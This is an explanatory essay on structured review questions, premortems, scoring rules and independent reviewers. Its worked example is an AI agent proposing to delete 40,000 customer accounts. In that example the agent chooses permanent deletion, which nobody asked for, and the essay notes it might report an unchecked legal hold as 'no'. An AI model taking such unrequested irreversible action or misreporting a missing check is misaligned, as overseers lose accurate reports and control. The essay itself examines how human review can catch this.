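In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether a list contains the right answer for the next patient. Suppose it does so with probability *p*. Taking the accuracy figures at face value, a student using the list will be right with probability 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*). The list improves on no aid when this exceeds 0.49:

0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*) > 0.49

0.32*p* > 0.06

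*p* > 0.19 (approximately)

A list that contained the right diagnosis for one patient in five would therefore make almost no difference to accuracy. In the experiment, the list contained the right diagnosis for half of the patients, and students with a list were right about 59% of the time overall. For a list to do better than the generic prompt, which had an accuracy of 0.53, *p* has to be above about 0.31.

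The threshold depends heavily on the uncertain drop to 0.43. If an incomplete list does no harm, a list improves accuracy as long as it has any chance of containing the right answer. If an incomplete list lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, the worst case in the confidence interval, and a complete list raises it by the estimated 23, then *p* must exceed about 0.39. A reasonable list of the common causes of breathlessness should meet even this threshold.

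But the calculation counts only right and wrong answers. It leaves out the additional time and gives every missed diagnosis the same weight, although the diagnoses missing from a real list would mostly be rare ones, some of them dangerous. The calculation also assumes one right answer per case, whereas a manuscript can contain both a libel and an unlicensed photograph. A list that mentions only photographs might help an editor find the unlicensed photograph but cause them to miss the libel.

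The value of *p* depends on who writes the list, and language models can now draft one in seconds. Jay Simon and Johannes Ulrich Siebert compared sets of objectives from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, with sets that professional analysts had written for six published studies. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* reports that the models' individual objectives were often reasonable. The sets as a whole were weaker, and Simon says in Kogod School of Business' *Our Approach to Learning* that the models struggled to make them coherent and free of repetition. Newer models have replaced all four. Repetition mainly wastes a reviewer's time, but an omission lowers *p*.

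Kämmer and colleagues gave students the list before the first patient, so their experiment does not show what would happen if students wrote down their own diagnoses first. The memory experiments suggest that writing first would protect recall. It might do less to stop students from choosing a diagnosis on the list over a correct one they had written themselves.

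## What the five questions cover, what they miss and how to write them

On a form, "Who?" alone could mean the people who made the proposal, those who would carry it out or those it might harm. A reviewer who thinks of one group may not consider the others. Unlike a content-specific list, sub-questions make the five questions more precise without tying them to a single subject.

### A brief for deleting 40,000 accounts

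Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks on the shop's computers, to maintain its customer database. The agent proposes deleting 40,000 inactive customer accounts, and a data manager has to approve or reject the proposal. The agent has already filled in the brief.

| Question | Agent's answer |
|---|---|
| Who asked for this? | The database team, which told the agent to reduce storage costs |
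| Who would it affect? | 40,000 customers, and the support staff who would deal with complaints |
| What exactly would happen? | Permanent deletion of each account, with its order history and saved addresses |
| What is the evidence? | A search of the login records, which found 40,000 accounts with no login for two years |
| When would it take effect? | Sunday at 2 a.m. |
| How old are the data? | Nine days |
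| Where would it apply? | The live customer database, for every country where the shop sells |
| Why do this? | To save storage and to hold less personal data that a thief could steal |
| On what grounds? | The shop's policy of deleting accounts after two years without a login |

The first answer shows that nobody asked the agent to delete accounts. The database team wanted lower costs, and the agent chose deletion as the means, so the manager may want to check that the team agrees. The customers, who have the most to lose, took no part in the proposal.

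An answer to "what" should be precise enough that two readers picture the same thing. "Clean up inactive accounts" could mean hiding, archiving or deleting them. Asking for the evidence also reveals how the agent defined "inactive". The agent went by logins, but a customer who has not logged in for two years may still have an unspent gift card.

"When" covers both the start time and the age of the data. The manager can tell from the start time how long there is to object, and that nobody would be in the office to notice a mistake before Monday. The age of the data matters because a customer who logged in last week is still on the list, so the agent should repeat the search just before deleting anything.

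"Where" sets the limits of the proposal. This one covers every country, so the manager should check that the two-year policy does too.

"Why" needs to be split into purpose and grounds. The purpose is what somebody hopes to achieve, and the grounds are the rule or standard that justifies the action. Deleting accounts after one year, for example, would serve the same purpose but break the shop's policy.

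### The accounts under a legal hold

Every answer in the brief is true, and a careful manager might approve the deletion after a fresh search. But suppose some customers are suing the shop over a heater that caught fire. The shop's lawyers have issued a legal hold, an instruction to preserve the records of everyone who bought the heater because a court may need them as evidence. The hold covers 312 of the 40,000 accounts, and the lawyers keep the list in their own files.

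A manager who knew about the lawsuit might remember it on reading "Who would it affect?" or "On what grounds?", but the brief already gives a reasonable answer to both, so the manager has no obvious reason to look further. The agent could not have found the hold by searching more carefully, because the login records contain nothing about it.

The shop could add the question "Does any law, contract or legal hold require us to keep any of these records?" To answer it, somebody would have to compare the 40,000 accounts with the lawyers' list. They would find the 312 accounts, and the agent could exclude them from the deletion. But this question is content-specific, and whoever wrote the brief would have needed to know about legal holds to include it.

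A more generic version would be "For which of these cases might the general rule be wrong?" The manager might then think of gift cards, legal holds, both or neither. The shop could use the generic questions for every proposal and add a few specific ones for deletions.

Asking "Can we undo this?" might persuade the manager to have the agent disable the accounts for 90 days before deleting them, though it would not alert them to the lawsuit. The lawyers or a returning customer could then object while the records still existed. If nobody noticed the problem within 90 days, the shop would still destroy the evidence.

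### Other gaps in the five questions

The five questions leave out several matters, including reversibility and "how", although Hermagoras and many journalists included "how" in their questions. Here, asking "how" would show whether the agent planned to delete all the accounts at once or in small batches that somebody could inspect.

The brief also gives a reason for deletion without mentioning any alternative. The shop could archive the accounts, delete only the saved addresses, or do nothing, which might cost very little. If each account takes up 100 kilobytes, all 40,000 occupy about 4 gigabytes, less than many phones use for photographs. Asking "why" revealed the aim of saving storage, but the manager would also have to ask "how much" to learn that deletion would save very little.

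Engineers have a method for questions about quantity, the Structured What-If Technique. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how a group using it combines "what if" questions with guidewords such as "timing" and "amount". For the deletion, the group might ask what would happen if a mistake in a date made the search return 400,000 accounts.

Reviewers should consider the likelihood and the size of a harm separately. The shop will probably delete the account of somebody who wanted to return, but that customer can open another. Destroying evidence is less likely but much more serious. If asked only how risky the deletion is, the manager could easily think of just the likely, minor harm.

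Doctors face the same problem with rare but dangerous illnesses. In *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning (2016) proposed four questions for a doctor who has reached a first diagnosis. The questions are whether there is a threat to life or limb to rule out, what else the illness could be, whether the evidence is sufficient, and whether the surroundings or anyone's emotions are influencing the decision. The last covers the reviewer's own state of mind, which none of the five questions does. But Chew and colleagues evaluated the set only by asking experts for their opinions, so they did not show that it prevents wrong diagnoses. A longer list they reproduce includes another useful question, whether the doctor has to decide now or can wait.

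A reviewer can also write down what would change the verdict. For example, the data manager might decide to reject the deletion if more than 1% of the accounts had placed a telephone order in the past two years. Somebody can check that condition more easily than a statement like "I am fairly comfortable with it".

An AI agent that fills in the brief may answer this question badly. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had language models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 other events, such as whether an airline would file for bankruptcy. The models made nine forecasts for each game and about 30 for each of the other events. The researchers then looked for cruxes, which are factual questions that the forecasts disagreed on and whose answers could have changed the conclusion.

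Models also tried to predict these cruxes in advance. Their predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than when the researchers pooled the predicted and actual cruxes and relabelled them at random. In the basketball case, the model making the predictions had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts, so missing information does not explain the result. Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed many.

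Reber and colleagues therefore recommend comparing many runs when the stakes are high. For the data manager, this would mean having the agent assess the deletion several times and looking at where its assessments differ. However, this method reveals only the points on which the runs disagree. If the agent assumed every time that the shop was free to delete the records, the legal hold would not show up as a crux.

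### Twelve questions about a recommendation

The questions so far mostly concern the proposal itself. *Before You Make That Big Decision…* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2011) also examines how a team arrived at its recommendation. Its 12 questions are for executives who have to accept a team's proposal, reject it or pass it on. The paper argues that people cannot detect their own biases but can often detect other people's, so a reviewer is in a good position to look for the team's.

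| Group | Matters covered |
|---|---|
| Questions for reviewers to ask themselves | The team's self-interest; its attachment to the proposal; dissent within the team |
| Questions to ask the team | Misleading analogies; alternatives; information wanted in a year; origin of the numbers; assuming that success in one area carries over to another; attachment to past decisions |
| Questions about the proposal | Overoptimistic forecasts; a worst case that is not bad enough; excessive caution |

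Kahneman and colleagues advise against putting the question about self-interest to the team, because it would sound like an accusation. In one example, a sales team recommends cutting prices, and the vice president should recognise that this would affect the team's commissions. The answer to "Who asked for this?" would be the sales team, but that might not remind the vice president of the commissions. An instruction to cut storage costs could similarly bias an AI agent's proposals, even though the agent earns no commission.

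The sixth question is meant to counter omission neglect. The reviewer asks what information the team would want if it faced the same decision in a year, and whether it can get any of that information now. In another example, a chief executive found a proposed acquisition compelling until he realised he had not seen a legal review of the other company's patents. The missing review might not matter if he wanted the company for its customers, but it was critical if he wanted its products.

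This question seems to be among the most likely of the 12 to uncover the legal hold. A manager who imagines defending the deletion a year later might want proof that nobody had needed the records. But the manager still has to think of looking for that proof. Kahneman and colleagues also recommend listing the information needed for each type of decision.

They require the reviewer to be completely independent of the team. Executives lose that independence if they choose team members whose opinions they already know, or let the team see which answer they prefer. One warning sign is people carrying out the plan before the decision. The data manager would therefore be a poor reviewer of the deletion if they had set the storage cost target.

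Conroy, Faught and colleagues (2023), in *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, give similar advice for radiotherapy, where staff use checklists to find errors in treatment plans. They say these checks work best when the person who did the original task takes no part.

Kahneman and colleagues intend their questions for decisions that are both important and recurring, such as approving research projects or medium-sized acquisitions. Going through all 12 for every small change to a database would take more time than most of the changes justify.

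### The premortem

For the question about the worst case, Kahneman and colleagues recommend a premortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein. As Klein explains in *Performing a Project Premortem*, people assume that the project has failed and ask what did go wrong, rather than discussing what might go wrong as they would in an ordinary critique.

A leader explains the plan to the team and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one reason each until the group has recorded them all. The manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In a military project, a previously silent team member said during the exercise that the software would run poorly on laptops in the field.

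A premortem on the account deletion might uncover the legal hold if one of the lawyers took part. If only database staff took part, it might produce a long list of technical failures instead.

An online chapter, *The premortem*, describes the academic evidence as thin. In a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, people who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein's article cites this experiment and wrongly credits the technique with a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly.

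Gallop and Bischoff did assess quality in a 2016 study. They had 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, look for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. An expert panel then scored the risks without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project behind the exercise. This is the most relevant result for reviewers, although it comes from only about 20 teams.

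Finding reasons for failure may not lead anyone to act on them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Premortems reduced people's confidence, but also led them to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Premortems did not affect whether people acted to improve their results. The participants were considering their own performance, so people reviewing someone else's plan may be less inclined to blame outside causes.

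### The claim of seven percentage points

Kahneman and colleagues support their approach with a McKinsey study in which organisations that worked to reduce bias had returns up to seven percentage points higher. The abstract of their article says that companies raised their returns by this amount when they worked to reduce bias, a causal claim that the study cannot support.

In *The case for behavioral strategy*, Lovallo and Sibony (2010) asked managers about 1,048 major decisions and how far they had used each of 17 practices. Eight practices were about analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and the other nine were about the decision process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's. Among the 673 decisions with figures for return on investment, returns were 6.9 percentage points higher in the quarter of decisions with the best process than in the quarter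 with the worst, so a company with an average process would probably have less to gain.

Even that difference may have other causes. Well-managed companies may hold better discussions and also earn higher returns. The managers also knew how their decisions had turned out, and people tend to remember a successful decision as a well-run one. Lovallo and Sibony acknowledge this problem. They asked about a typical decision and left the questions about performance until the end, but the managers still knew the outcome when they answered.

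The benefit of a good process is also hard to separate from that of good analysis, because almost no decision with a very strong process had very poor analysis. Returns differed by 5.3 points between the quarter of decisions with the best analysis and the quarter with the worst, a gap not much smaller than the one for process.

The study also did not test the 12 questions, which appeared a year later. Some of the practices in the study resemble the questions, but managers did not report using the set. The 2011 article describes only three executives using it, and all three avoided serious problems. Reviewers use the fourth question to check for arguments that rely on memorable successes, and the same check applies to these three cases.

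### Tests of the five questions

There seems to be no published experiment comparing reviewers given the five questions with reviewers given no prompt. The nearest tests come from software development, where analysts ask future users what a new system should do.

For *Directed Questions for Structured Interviews in Requirements Determination* (1998), Rogich and Browne interviewed 45 adults about a system for buying groceries online, which was still a novelty. One group answered questions based on who, what, when, where, how and why. The second answered questions based on a theory of how people organise knowledge. The third answered questions about goals, tasks and information, and prompts to imagine scenarios and counterarguments. All three groups had about the same number of prompts.

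| Type of question | Requirements named | General topics | Detailed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who, what, when, where, how, why | 30.8 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| Based on knowledge structure | 40.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| Based on goals and tasks | 66.3 | 9.1 | 19.3 |

The difference in general topics was not significant, so people given the familiar question words may have thought of nearly as many kinds of requirement, but they went into much less detail. *User Requirements Elicitation* (Snell-Siddle, 2002) also found that the task-based questions produced more requirements, this time for a personnel system.

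*Effect of Prompting Techniques and Learning Styles on Requirements Elicitation* (Jan, 2016) repeated the comparison in writing with 97 computer science students, who described an educational game. Students with the task-based questions gave an average of 13.5 requirements about the game's goals, compared with 2.3 for students with the question words. But the task-based form had 24 prompts and the other had 16, so the extra questions may account for some of the difference. Half of the students with the question words complained of confusing questions, compared with 27% of the others. The question-word form included "Where do they affect the system?", which is hard to answer about a game that does not exist yet.

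These studies suggest that bare question words are a poor choice when better questions are available, but they do not show whether the words are better than no prompts. Rogich and Browne used the words as the control condition because they assumed such prompts give no substantive help, but they had no unprompted group to test this. The participants were also describing a new product rather than looking for faults in a proposal.

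*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Peng, 2026) compared results with and without the questions, but for giving instructions to AI models. Its framework adds three headings to the five questions, covering how to do the task, how much to produce and what tone to use. Three models carried out 60 tasks, and a language model scored how well the results served the user's aims. Instructions written with the framework scored 4.61 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for short requests. The gain was large for business analysis, but scores fell for travel planning. The longer instructions also contained details that the short ones lacked, so the extra information may have mattered more than the eight headings.

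### Wording and length

Each question should cover one matter. If the brief asked "Is the deletion safe and legal?", a "yes" might refer to only one. An agent asked both when the deletion would happen and how old the data were could give only the date of the deletion. Conroy and colleagues recommend simple, direct and unambiguous language that keeps the specialist terms of the field. "Legal hold" should therefore stay in the shop's question, with a short definition for staff who don't know it.

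A brief also needs a place for evidence. Conroy and colleagues advise checkers to write down the actual value, such as a radiation dose, next to the printed permitted limits, so that a value outside them is easy to notice. The shop could replace a tick box for "legal holds checked" with spaces for the date of the lawyers' list and the number of matching accounts. Somebody could still invent a number, but a second person could check it against the list.

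The form should allow "unknown" as an answer. An agent without access to the lawyers' files cannot truthfully say whether any accounts are under a hold. If it must answer "yes" or "no", it may choose "no" because its own search found none, and the manager would then mistake a missing check for a completed one. To prevent reviewers from using "unknown" to save effort, the form can require them to explain why they don't know and who could find out. How an "unknown" should affect the verdict depends on how the shop combines the answers.

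"Not applicable" needs its own box, because a blank space does not show whether the reviewer skipped the question deliberately. Media Helping Media's *The questions every journalist should ask* advises reporters to run through the six question words routinely but lets them leave some unanswered if they do so deliberately.

No study here establishes an ideal length. Chew's set has four questions and Kahneman's has 12, but no trial justifies either number. Conroy and colleagues warn that too many checklists cause "checklist fatigue" and recommend concentrating on steps that are critical, often missed and likely to cause the most harm if missed. On that basis, the shop should keep the question about legal holds even if it has to drop the one about who asked for the deletion. It could also use a short brief for changes it can easily undo and a longer one for permanent deletions.

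Conroy and colleagues also recommend piloting a checklist in simulated conditions before staff start using it, then reviewing it regularly and retiring it if it is no longer needed. The shop could give several managers a mock proposal that includes accounts under a legal hold, then record how many managers found those accounts, how long the brief took to complete, and which questions people skipped.

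## From answers to a decision

The brief contains no verdict, so after reading every answer about the 40,000 accounts, the online shop's data manager still has to use those answers to decide on an approval or a rejection. The order of the work can affect the result. It is best for the manager to list the relevant considerations from memory first, then answer each question separately, and give a verdict only at the end.

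The manager writes the list before opening the brief because printed items can make other items harder to recall, and because a completed brief looks as if it covers everything. To write it, the manager needs to know only that the agent wants to delete inactive accounts. If they have already written "gift cards?", they will notice that the brief never mentions them.

The manager should answer the questions separately because a good answer to one can make the others look better, which psychologists call the halo effect. A manager who is pleased about the storage savings may read the evidence about inactivity too generously. The verdict comes last because people who have already reached a conclusion tend to look for support for it and interpret ambiguous facts in its favour. If the verdict came first, the remaining answers would become a justification for it.

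### The mediating assessments protocol

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019), Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony turned the second and third steps into a procedure for company decisions called the mediating assessments protocol. Reviewers rate all the key attributes before they discuss the verdict, and each rating is called a mediating assessment.

Their main example is a board deciding whether to buy another company. A team investigates the company and writes a report, with a chapter on each issue, such as hidden liabilities or the fit between the two cultures. Normally the board would discuss the report and vote. Under the protocol, the team ends each chapter with a rating of how strongly its evidence counts for or against the deal, leaving aside how important the topic is. Board members consider each rating, first individually and then as a group,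 and make no general comments about the deal until they have finished. They then look at all the ratings together, discuss the deal as a whole and vote. They stop early only if they find something that rules out the deal, such as accounting fraud.

The article also describes a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol's main features. The firm used to describe founders in words, but a reader could take "strong" as praise or as faint doubt, depending on what they already thought of the company. Its partners now compare each founder with named founders they have met before, one skill at a time. They also let no one summarize the case for investing until they have reviewed every rating.

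Members of the firm said that the new process saved time and had led to better decisions on several investments. But they had no figures, and according to the article, the effects would probably take years to measure. The argument for the protocol therefore rests mainly on research into job interviews.

### Evidence from job interviews

In 1956, when Kahneman was serving in the Israeli army, interviewers' overall ratings of recruits predicted success poorly. He had the interviewers score six attributes instead, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. The average score predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating given after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average predicted performance best. This explains why the protocol keeps intuition but moves it to the end. In an interview reported in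 the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that one of the protocol's essential purposes was to "delay intuition".

Many later studies have compared unstructured interviews with structured ones, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers. The usual measure is validity, the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the main meta-analyses in 2022 and estimated a validity of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Ratings from structured interviews therefore account for about 18% of the variance in job performance, and ratings from unstructured interviews for about 4%.

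An influential 1998 summary gave higher figures, 0.51 and 0.38. Companies can measure performance only for the people they hired, who differ less from one another than applicants as a whole, which lowers the correlation. Earlier analysts corrected for this, but Sackett and colleagues argue that they applied large corrections to many studies that needed little or none. Their revision lowered both estimates but widened the gap between them.

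The size of the gap is still uncertain because the estimates combine two meta-analyses that disagree. After the revision, one gives validities of 0.37 for structured and 0.27 for unstructured interviews, while the other gives 0.45 and 0.18. *Are Job Interviews Failing Us* (Recruiting News Network, 2024) reports that a newer meta-analysis, *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), found that interviews explained only 9% of the differences in performance, which corresponds to a validity of 0.30.

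Unlike unstructured interviews, structured ones also usually take their questions from an analysis of the job and use defined rating scales, so we cannot tell from the figures how much of the benefit comes from delaying the verdict. The interviewers were also judging people rather than proposals. Still, this is the best evidence that separate answers to fixed questions lead to better judgments, because the researchers could check the judgments against what happened later.

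### Do reviewers stick to their first score?

Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also argue that people form impressions quickly and change them slowly. If so, reviewers who give an early verdict may change it too little when they learn something new, a bias called anchoring. Scientific conferences are a good place to look for anchoring, because reviewers often score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then revise the score. At NeurIPS 2016, a large machine-learning conference, the scores changed in only 9.8% of reviews, but this may be because the replies were unconvincing.

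*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in which the new information was clearly favourable. Each of 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, reviewed the same invented paper during a 30-minute video call. The paper described a tool for flagging untrustworthy products in online shops. Half saw the paper's main result as an animated chart showing an improvement from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw the animation frozen on a frame showing an improvement to only 2.23.

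After the second group submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The reviewers then saw the full animation and could revise their reviews. The paper's authors hadn't caused the fault, so reviewers had no reason to mark the paper down for it. Without anchoring, their revised scores should have matched those of the group that saw the full animation from the start.

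| Average score | Frozen chart, first score | Frozen chart, revised score | Full chart from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

"Evaluation" was a score for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions. The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of the group with the full chart on either measure (*p* = 0.61 for both). Only 15 of the 54 people who first saw the frozen chart changed their overall score. Anchoring could explain this, but most of them may simply have had no reason to change it, since the better result raised scores by only about half a point on average.

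However, the trial could hardly have detected anchoring in the overall score. The first scores were 0.52 points below those of the other group, a difference that was not quite significant (*p* = 0.058), so the trial would have found no significant anchoring even if nobody had revised their overall score. The evaluation score is better evidence, because the first gap was clearly significant (*p* = 0.0096) and the revisions closed it completely.

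Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores varied more than they had planned for, which made an effect harder to detect. Their reviewers also had no colleagues or authors watching, so they had no public position to defend. The 13 reviewers with low confidence in their first review ended about half a point below similar reviewers who saw the full chart, but the groups were too small to support a conclusion.

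The trial therefore weakens one argument for delaying the verdict, but it tested only what reviewers do with new evidence they are given. A data manager who has already decided to approve the deletion may never ask the lawyers for their list.

### The Safer Dx instrument

Researchers who study diagnostic errors use the Safer Dx instrument, a question set that leaves the verdict until last. A reviewer reads a patient's medical records and decides whether the clinicians missed an opportunity to make a correct or timely diagnosis. Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) tested the original version, for primary care, in *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*. The first 11 items were about the diagnostic process, such as whether the patient's history suggested another diagnosis that nobody considered. In the twelfth, the reviewer gave a conclusion "based on all the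 above questions".

*Recommendations for using the Revised Safer Dx Instrument* (2019) adapted the Safer Dx Instrument for all healthcare settings. The revised version has 13 items, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Khan, Bradford and colleagues (2025) explain in *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* that reviewers use the first 12 items to inform their overall impression on the thirteenth, rather than adding up the ratings. The thirteenth item alone determines whether there was an error.

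In the 2016 test, one doctor used the original instrument on 389 records that at least two other doctors had already reviewed. The doctor's verdict matched the earlier one in 84% of cases. The doctor identified 71% of the cases with an error and cleared 90% of those without one. No doctor reviewed the same records without the instrument for comparison, so the test does not show how much the questions helped.

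All 11 items correlated with the verdict. The strongest correlation, 0.81, was for the item on whether the first assessment had been appropriate, which is close to asking for the verdict. The other correlations are also hard to interpret, because the same doctor gave all the answers. A reviewer who spots an error early can decide on the verdict and then fill in the other items to match, even if the verdict comes last on the form.

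### Rules for combining answers

The Safer Dx instrument and the mediating assessments protocol both end with an overall judgment, in which reviewers weigh all the answers as they see fit. The main alternatives are a weighted sum and a minimum or veto rule.

For a weighted sum, reviewers give each factor a weight for its importance, score each option on each factor, multiply each score by the factor's weight and add up the results for each option. *Evidence-Based Strategies to Improve Workplace Decisions* (Dalal and Bolunmez, 2016) recommends this method and cites a meta-analysis from 2000 in which such mechanical methods outperformed expert judgment by about 10% on average, in fields including medicine, finance and education.

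Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against explicit weights, partly because executives reject them, but this does not show that weights give worse results. The better reason they give is that criteria can interact, which a simple sum cannot take into account. For example, login data that are nine days old matter a great deal only if the shop cannot restore a deleted account.

A sum can also hide a fatal fault. Suppose the shop scores each proposal from 0 to 4 on five questions and approves any that averages at least 3.

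| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the deletion serve a useful purpose? | 4 |
| Is the evidence of inactivity good? | 4 |
| Is the timing suitable? | 4 |
| Is the scope clear? | 4 |
| Is the shop free to delete these records? | 0 |

The average is (4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 5 = 3.2, so the shop approves the deletion and destroys evidence that a court may need. Under a veto rule, the zero on the last question blocks approval whatever the other scores are.

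The shop could instead give the last question more weight, but that question would need more than a quarter of the total weight to bring this proposal below 3. Even at 30%, the proposal would pass if its last score rose from 0 to 1. Adding questions makes the problem worse. With 12 equally weighted questions, a proposal could score 0 on three and 4 on the rest and still average 3.

Something similar could happen with a formula that Al-Mutairi and colleagues derived from the original Safer Dx items. Higher totals mean that an error is less likely, and the researchers suggest that an institution might treat a total of 1.90 or more as no error. Suppose a reviewer is certain that the clinicians misread test results that pointed to another diagnosis, but finds no other fault. The case would total about 1.93 and count as no error, because each of the two items about test results has only a tenth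 the weight of the items about the initial assessment. The reviewer would probably mark down some of the other items too, though. The weights came from a statistical fit to the 389 cases, so they reflect what best predicted the earlier verdicts, not how serious each fault is.

Vetoes can also block sound proposals. If reviewers wrongly give a sound proposal a zero on 5% of questions, and these mistakes are unrelated, a veto on all five questions would block about 23% of sound proposals. With 12 questions, it would block about 46%. A minimum rule, which requires every answer to reach a certain score, has the same weakness because it gives every question a veto.

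Vetoes are best limited to the few faults that no other merit can make up for. In the mediating assessments protocol, reviewers similarly consider "make-or-break" matters first. For a new technology, they would ask whether it works at all before discussing its cost. This order also saves them from completing a long brief for a proposal they will have to reject.

The rule also determines how an answer of "unknown" counts. If the manager does not know whether the shop may delete the records and the shop leaves that question out of the average, the proposal scores 4.0 and does better than if the manager had found the legal hold. When the answer to a question with a veto is "unknown", the manager should send the proposal back until somebody has the answer.

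For decisions like the deletion, a few vetoes followed by an overall judgment seem most sensible. A weighted sum is more attractive when an organisation repeatedly makes the same kind of decision and can check the results, as with hiring, because it can then correct the weights.

### Independent reviewers

A second reviewer can notice points that the first missed. Suppose each reviewer recalls 44% of the relevant points, as the business students did on average, and misses 56%. If their omissions are unrelated, two reviewers would both miss 0.56 × 0.56, or about 31%, of the points. Together they would recall 69%. A third reviewer would raise this to 82%.

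In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same points, because some points are obvious to nearly everyone and others to hardly anyone. Suppose half the points are obvious and half are obscure, and each reviewer recalls 80% of the obvious points and 8% of the obscure ones. Each reviewer then recalls 44% of all points. Two reviewers together recall 96% of the obvious points and 15% of the obscure ones, or about 56% of the total. The second reviewer therefore adds 12 percentage points, compared with 25 if the reviewers' omissions were independent.

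Two data managers with the same training would probably recall many of the same points, especially if both started from the agent's brief, and neither would be likely to know about the legal hold. A manager and a lawyer would have fewer points in common. If they had none in common, their combined coverage would reach 88%.

In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two doctors independently reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals with the revised Safer Dx instrument. They agreed on 299 patients, but only 18 of these were cases where both found an error. They disagreed about the other 48, and after discussion with senior colleagues they concluded that 32 of these were errors and 16 were not.

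These figures give 50 patients with errors, although the paper reports 52. On average, a doctor working alone would have found at most about 34 of the 50. The second reviewer therefore added many cases, even though both doctors had the same training and used the same questions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Reviewers should write down their answers before they see anyone else's, or they may start to make the same omissions. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues. They also cite studies in which members of grant panels disagreed much less after discussion. But a panel can also reach agreement by talking its one well-informed member out of a correct objection, so agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. A randomised trial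 at another machine-learning conference found no evidence of herding in reviewers' discussions, so the danger may depend on the setting, but writing answers down first takes little effort.

The reviewers then need to share their points before anyone gives a verdict. Suppose the shop asks four data managers and one lawyer to score the deletion from 0 to 4, and simply averages their scores. The managers each give it a 4, and the lawyer, the only one who knows about the hold, gives it a 0. The average is again 3.2, and the shop deletes the accounts.

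## Trials with reviewers of research papers and software code

Journal referees and programmers who check a colleague's code do much the same job as the shop's data manager. Researchers have tried out question sets on both groups. Some measured coverage, others measured how often two reviewers agreed, and a few measured correctness by comparing what reviewers found with known faults. High coverage or agreement does not guarantee correctness. Two managers may agree because both overlooked the legal hold, and a manager who answers every question may still wrongly approve the deletion.

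### Structured peer review at Elsevier

Most journals let referees write whatever they like. In August 2022, the publisher Elsevier added nine questions to the review forms of 220 journals. *Structured peer review* (Malički and Mehmani, 2024) analysed early reports from 23 of these journals on 107 manuscripts, each with two referees. Mehmani works for Elsevier, and both researchers had helped write the questions.

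Eight questions had an open text box, and the one on language editing had a yes-or-no menu.

| Question | Pairs of referees who agreed at least partly |
|---|---|
| Are the objectives and rationale clear? | 58% |
| Is there enough detail to replicate the study? | 60% |
| Are the statistics appropriate and well described? | 52% |
| Do the tables or figures need changes? | 64% |
| Do the data support the conclusions? | 53% |
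| Have the authors emphasised the study's strengths? | 64% |
| Have the authors stated its limitations? | 67% |
| Do the structure, flow or writing need improving? | 72% |
| Would language editing help? | 58% |

Referees could skip questions, but 92% answered all nine and nobody skipped more than two. They most often skipped the one about whether the data supported the conclusions, though only 5% did.

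About half the referees also pasted what looked like a complete traditional report into the comments box. These reports covered a median of four of the nine topics. Most discussed the methods and statistics, but referees asked for specific limitations in only 16% of them and asked the authors to emphasise their strengths in only one. Malički and Mehmani suggest that guiding referees with questions might therefore produce more thorough reviews.

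This comparison of coverage favours the form, though. A referee who is satisfied with the limitations section has no reason to mention it in a traditional report, but would write "yes" on the form. Some of the additional coverage may be checks that referees would have made anyway without reporting them. An editor still benefits from seeing these checks, provided the referee did check before writing "yes".

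Referees agreed least on the statistics and the conclusions, which matter most to whether a paper is sound. The scoring was fairly lenient, since two referees who gave the same basic answer counted as agreeing even if they asked for different changes. But pairs with a missing or unclear answer stayed in the total, which lowered the percentages.

The 58% agreement on language editing could arise by chance. If each referee answered "yes" for a random 70% of manuscripts, two referees would agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of them. Malički and Mehmani suggest that referees tolerate different numbers of mistakes, which a question alone does not change.

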